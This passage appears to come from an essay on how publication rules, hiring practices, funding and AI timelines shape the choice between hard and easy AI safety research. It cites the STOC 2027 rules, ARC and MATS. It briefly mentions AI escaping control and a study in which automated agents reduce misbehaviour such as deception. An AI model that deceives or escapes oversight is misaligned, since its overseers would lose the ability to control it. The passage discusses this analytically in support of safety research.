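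CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers, has no submission deadline. Authors can present a paper once one of two journals has accepted it, however many rounds of review that takes. If the acceptance comes too late for one year's programme, they can present the next year. Bengio proposed a similar system for machine learning in 2020.

None of this changes the date by which a student needs a paper for a job application. Rolling review also makes it easier to submit often, and Raffel reports that TMLR has had to introduce annual quotas for authors.

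Raffel has proposed three new venues, which he lists roughly from most to least ridiculous. The first is a journal that accepts only handwritten submissions, including the diagrams, so that every paper takes a person some effort. The second is a journal where AI reviews everything and decides within minutes, for a small fee. He thinks this could draw AI-generated papers away from established venues. The third is a conference that takes no submissions. Its committee would invite people who had published influential work in the past year or so, and they could talk about their current work.

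The third venue would help slow research most, because authors would have no deadline and no reason to split a result into more submissions. Raffel thinks a year is usually enough to get some sense of a paper's lasting influence. It may take longer in alignment, and in that case a committee looking back one year would tend to invite whoever had released a popular benchmark. A student without influential work would also have no way to apply. Raffel says he does not want to run any of these venues.

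### Limits on how much people submit

ICLR now limits each author to 20 submissions, and people who have never published at a major AI conference to one. Few people write 20 papers in a cycle, so the general limit should not affect most researchers' choice of problem. A fellow limited to one submission has a reason to combine three small papers into one good one, but also has more to lose if that paper depends on a risky idea.

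The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted stricter submission rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to make progress on important problems without understanding them. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and named, partly because the organisers want complete papers instead of drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Authors also had to post each paper publicly before the deadline of 2 November.

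Two weeks later, each paper needed a private video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explained the work. The video is meant to show that the author understands the result, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

Submissions rose despite these rules. The two previous conferences each received about 800, and the organisers guessed that this one would receive 1,200 to 1,600. In November, STOC's public list showed 1,665. There might have been many more without the rules, but a limit on each author cannot stop the number of authors from growing. If STOC accepts about as many papers as before, the average paper's chance has roughly halved, which matters most to someone who has written only one paper in two years. The video may partly make up for this, since someone who has spent two years on a problem should be able to talk about it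 for half an hour.

Making papers public has a less certain effect. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, points out that authors used to submit preliminary results and extend them before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on them. Now that anyone can build on them, some authors may hold a result back until it is fully worked out, and others may have AI rush out the extensions. The post also raises the concern that the five-paper limit could hurt students with a busy adviser, and that the video could hurt people who are not native English speakers.

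### Counting at most three works

Conference rules matter less if employers still count papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, complains that as theoretical computer science has come to rely more on metrics, students and young professors have published more papers, often with just enough in each to be publishable. He recommends a statement in which a group of theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The faculty also ask committees to test how well candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk.

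Limiting a committee to three results per candidate could change the incentives a great deal. In the earlier example of a hard problem and an easy one, a committee that counts every result has to value a hard result as much as 19.5 easy ones to make the hard problem worth choosing. If the committee counts at most three, someone who spends five years on easy problems gets no credit for the other 29 or so results, and a hard result has to be worth only about 1.9 easy ones. The figure is about 4.5 for a candidate with two years of work. It is still about 19 for a fellow with ten weeks, because a fellow seldom finishes more than three easy projects in that time.

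The limit therefore helps PhD students far more than fellows. People who published a lot before July 2026 also keep an advantage, and the limit succeeds only if the committee reads the three works. As a department chair, Fortnow had faculty candidates upload a single paper, and he is not sure that someone read it every time.

Mathematicians are considering similar changes. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) observe that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, and they want departments to hire on talks, discussion and oral examination rather than let papers alone decide. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, calls for academic incentives to change and says that the new ways of reviewing and hiring may temporarily increase the workload of faculty.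 The extra work would be a problem for AI safety programmes too. MATS could hardly examine 2,200 applicants orally, but it could examine the 50 or 100 who want an extension.

### Judging the attempt

An oral examination could also cover work that failed. A researcher who has spent two years on a hard problem without solving it should be able to explain which approaches they tried, why each one failed and what they would try next. An evaluator who gives credit for this explanation removes much of the pressure to have a result.

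Funding people instead of projects has a similar aim, since researchers do not have to promise a result. The evidence from Howard Hughes investigators is encouraging, although the institute may just be good at choosing people. ARC's year illustrates one advantage. If a grant had required ARC to prove the stronger conjecture, discovering that the conjecture was false would have counted as a failure.

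Long posts make it harder for a funder to notice when someone is idle or mistaken. On a hard problem, a lack of results is weak evidence of either. Suppose that one in five researchers on long posts has stopped making a serious attempt, and that the others work on a problem that takes three years on average to solve. Among those with no result after ten weeks, 21% are idle, barely more than in the whole group. After two years the share is 33%, so a funder who dismissed everyone without a result would lose two serious researchers for every idle one. Idle researchers become the majority of those without a result only after a little more than four years.

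A mentor who talks to the researcher every week can spot idleness much sooner. Mistakes are harder to catch, because the people making them work hard and can explain what they are doing. Able researchers and visitors at ARC worked on its conjecture, and the refutation came from outside the group after six months. An examiner who asked only about the quality of the mathematics would probably have been impressed. It would have been better to ask whether people should have been doing that mathematics at all, and ARC itself says they should not have put so much effort into it. A team could guard against this by giving each formal question to the newest model before assigning anyone to it, and again whenever a better model appears.

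Someone also has to decide beforehand what would count as failure. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance the team will find out within six to 12 months, because it is making a specific bet that could turn out to be wrong. MIRI took about three years to find out that its 2017 research programme was failing. A funder could reasonably give ARC several years of money and still ask after the first year whether the bet looks any better.

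### Whether there is time for long projects

Some people object that AI will overtake any project that takes years. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

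The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives much later dates. Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The two forecasts concern different milestones, and the panel answered in April and May. Even so, a funder who believes the first forecast should plan for about one more year of human research, while one who believes the second might plan for twenty or more.

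To see how this affects the choice of projects, suppose the hard problem takes three steps, each averaging a year, and that human work stops mattering once AI can replace the researchers. An easy result still takes eight weeks.

| Time left | One team solves the hard problem | At least one of ten separate teams solves it | One team completes the first step | Value a hard result needs, in easy results |
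|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8% | 57% | 63% | 80 |
| Two years | 32% | 98% | 86% | 38 |
| Five years | 88% | nearly 100% | 99% | 24 |
| Twenty years | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 21 |

With a year left, most people should work on quick questions unless solving the hard problem would be worth as much as answering about 80 of them. If it would, a funder should pay many teams to attempt the hard problem at once. With five years left, one careful team is nearly enough, and nine more would mostly repeat its work.

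MATS made this argument when recruiting for summer 2023. Since 2022, it has tried to have as many people working on AI safety in parallel as is prudent, because it expects very capable AI fairly soon. It wrote that more careful serial research would seem prudent if there were more time, because growing the field quickly carries risks. The 57% figure for ten teams is something of an upper limit, because it assumes that each team's chances are independent. If all ten learned the same flawed approach from the same few mentors, their joint chance would be closer to 8%.

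Few funders are sure of either forecast. A funder who thinks one year and twenty years are equally likely should still back the hard problem if solving it is worth more than about 21 easy results, because nearly all the research would take place in the twenty-year case. This assumes that an easy result is equally valuable in both cases, but it may be worth more if only a year remains, because nobody will have time for the other easy results.

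Christiano defends long research projects even assuming that time is short. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then slow AI development, but he expects them to gain months or years, not decades, and to spend much of their attention on immediate threats. AI systems might help, though he warns that their conceptual research could still be poor. People who had already worked out an alternative would be in a much better position than people starting from nothing.

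He also names one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, which is that AI could escape control because developers apply existing methods badly, even though those methods may be good enough in principle. In that case, more people should be working on applying them well. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the overall risk from 20% to 19.6%. This is a guess, and he runs ARC and was recruiting for it in the same post. But it shows that a long project can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed.

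### What AI could finish

A team that runs out of time may be able to hand its work over. In the table, a team with one year has an 8% chance of solving the hard problem but a 63% chance of completing the first step. If AI systems could do the remaining two steps, the 63% figure would matter more.

So far, AI does best on the parts of research where someone can check the answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately left out problems that are hard to supervise, including eliciting latent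 knowledge. Agents did much worse on the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

A one-year forecast also weakens the case for some short projects, because a fellow who spends ten weeks lowering a misbehaviour score is doing work that agents already do well. ARC drew the same lesson about formal mathematics. Perhaps people should start with the slow work of deciding what the question is and what would count as an answer, which comes before any score or proof.

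ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible, so it will soon have more evidence on how much of it AI can do. The OpenAI model could refute the stronger conjecture because ARC had already stated it precisely. The matching sampling principle matters more to ARC, but it still depends on an informal idea of what "mechanistic" means.
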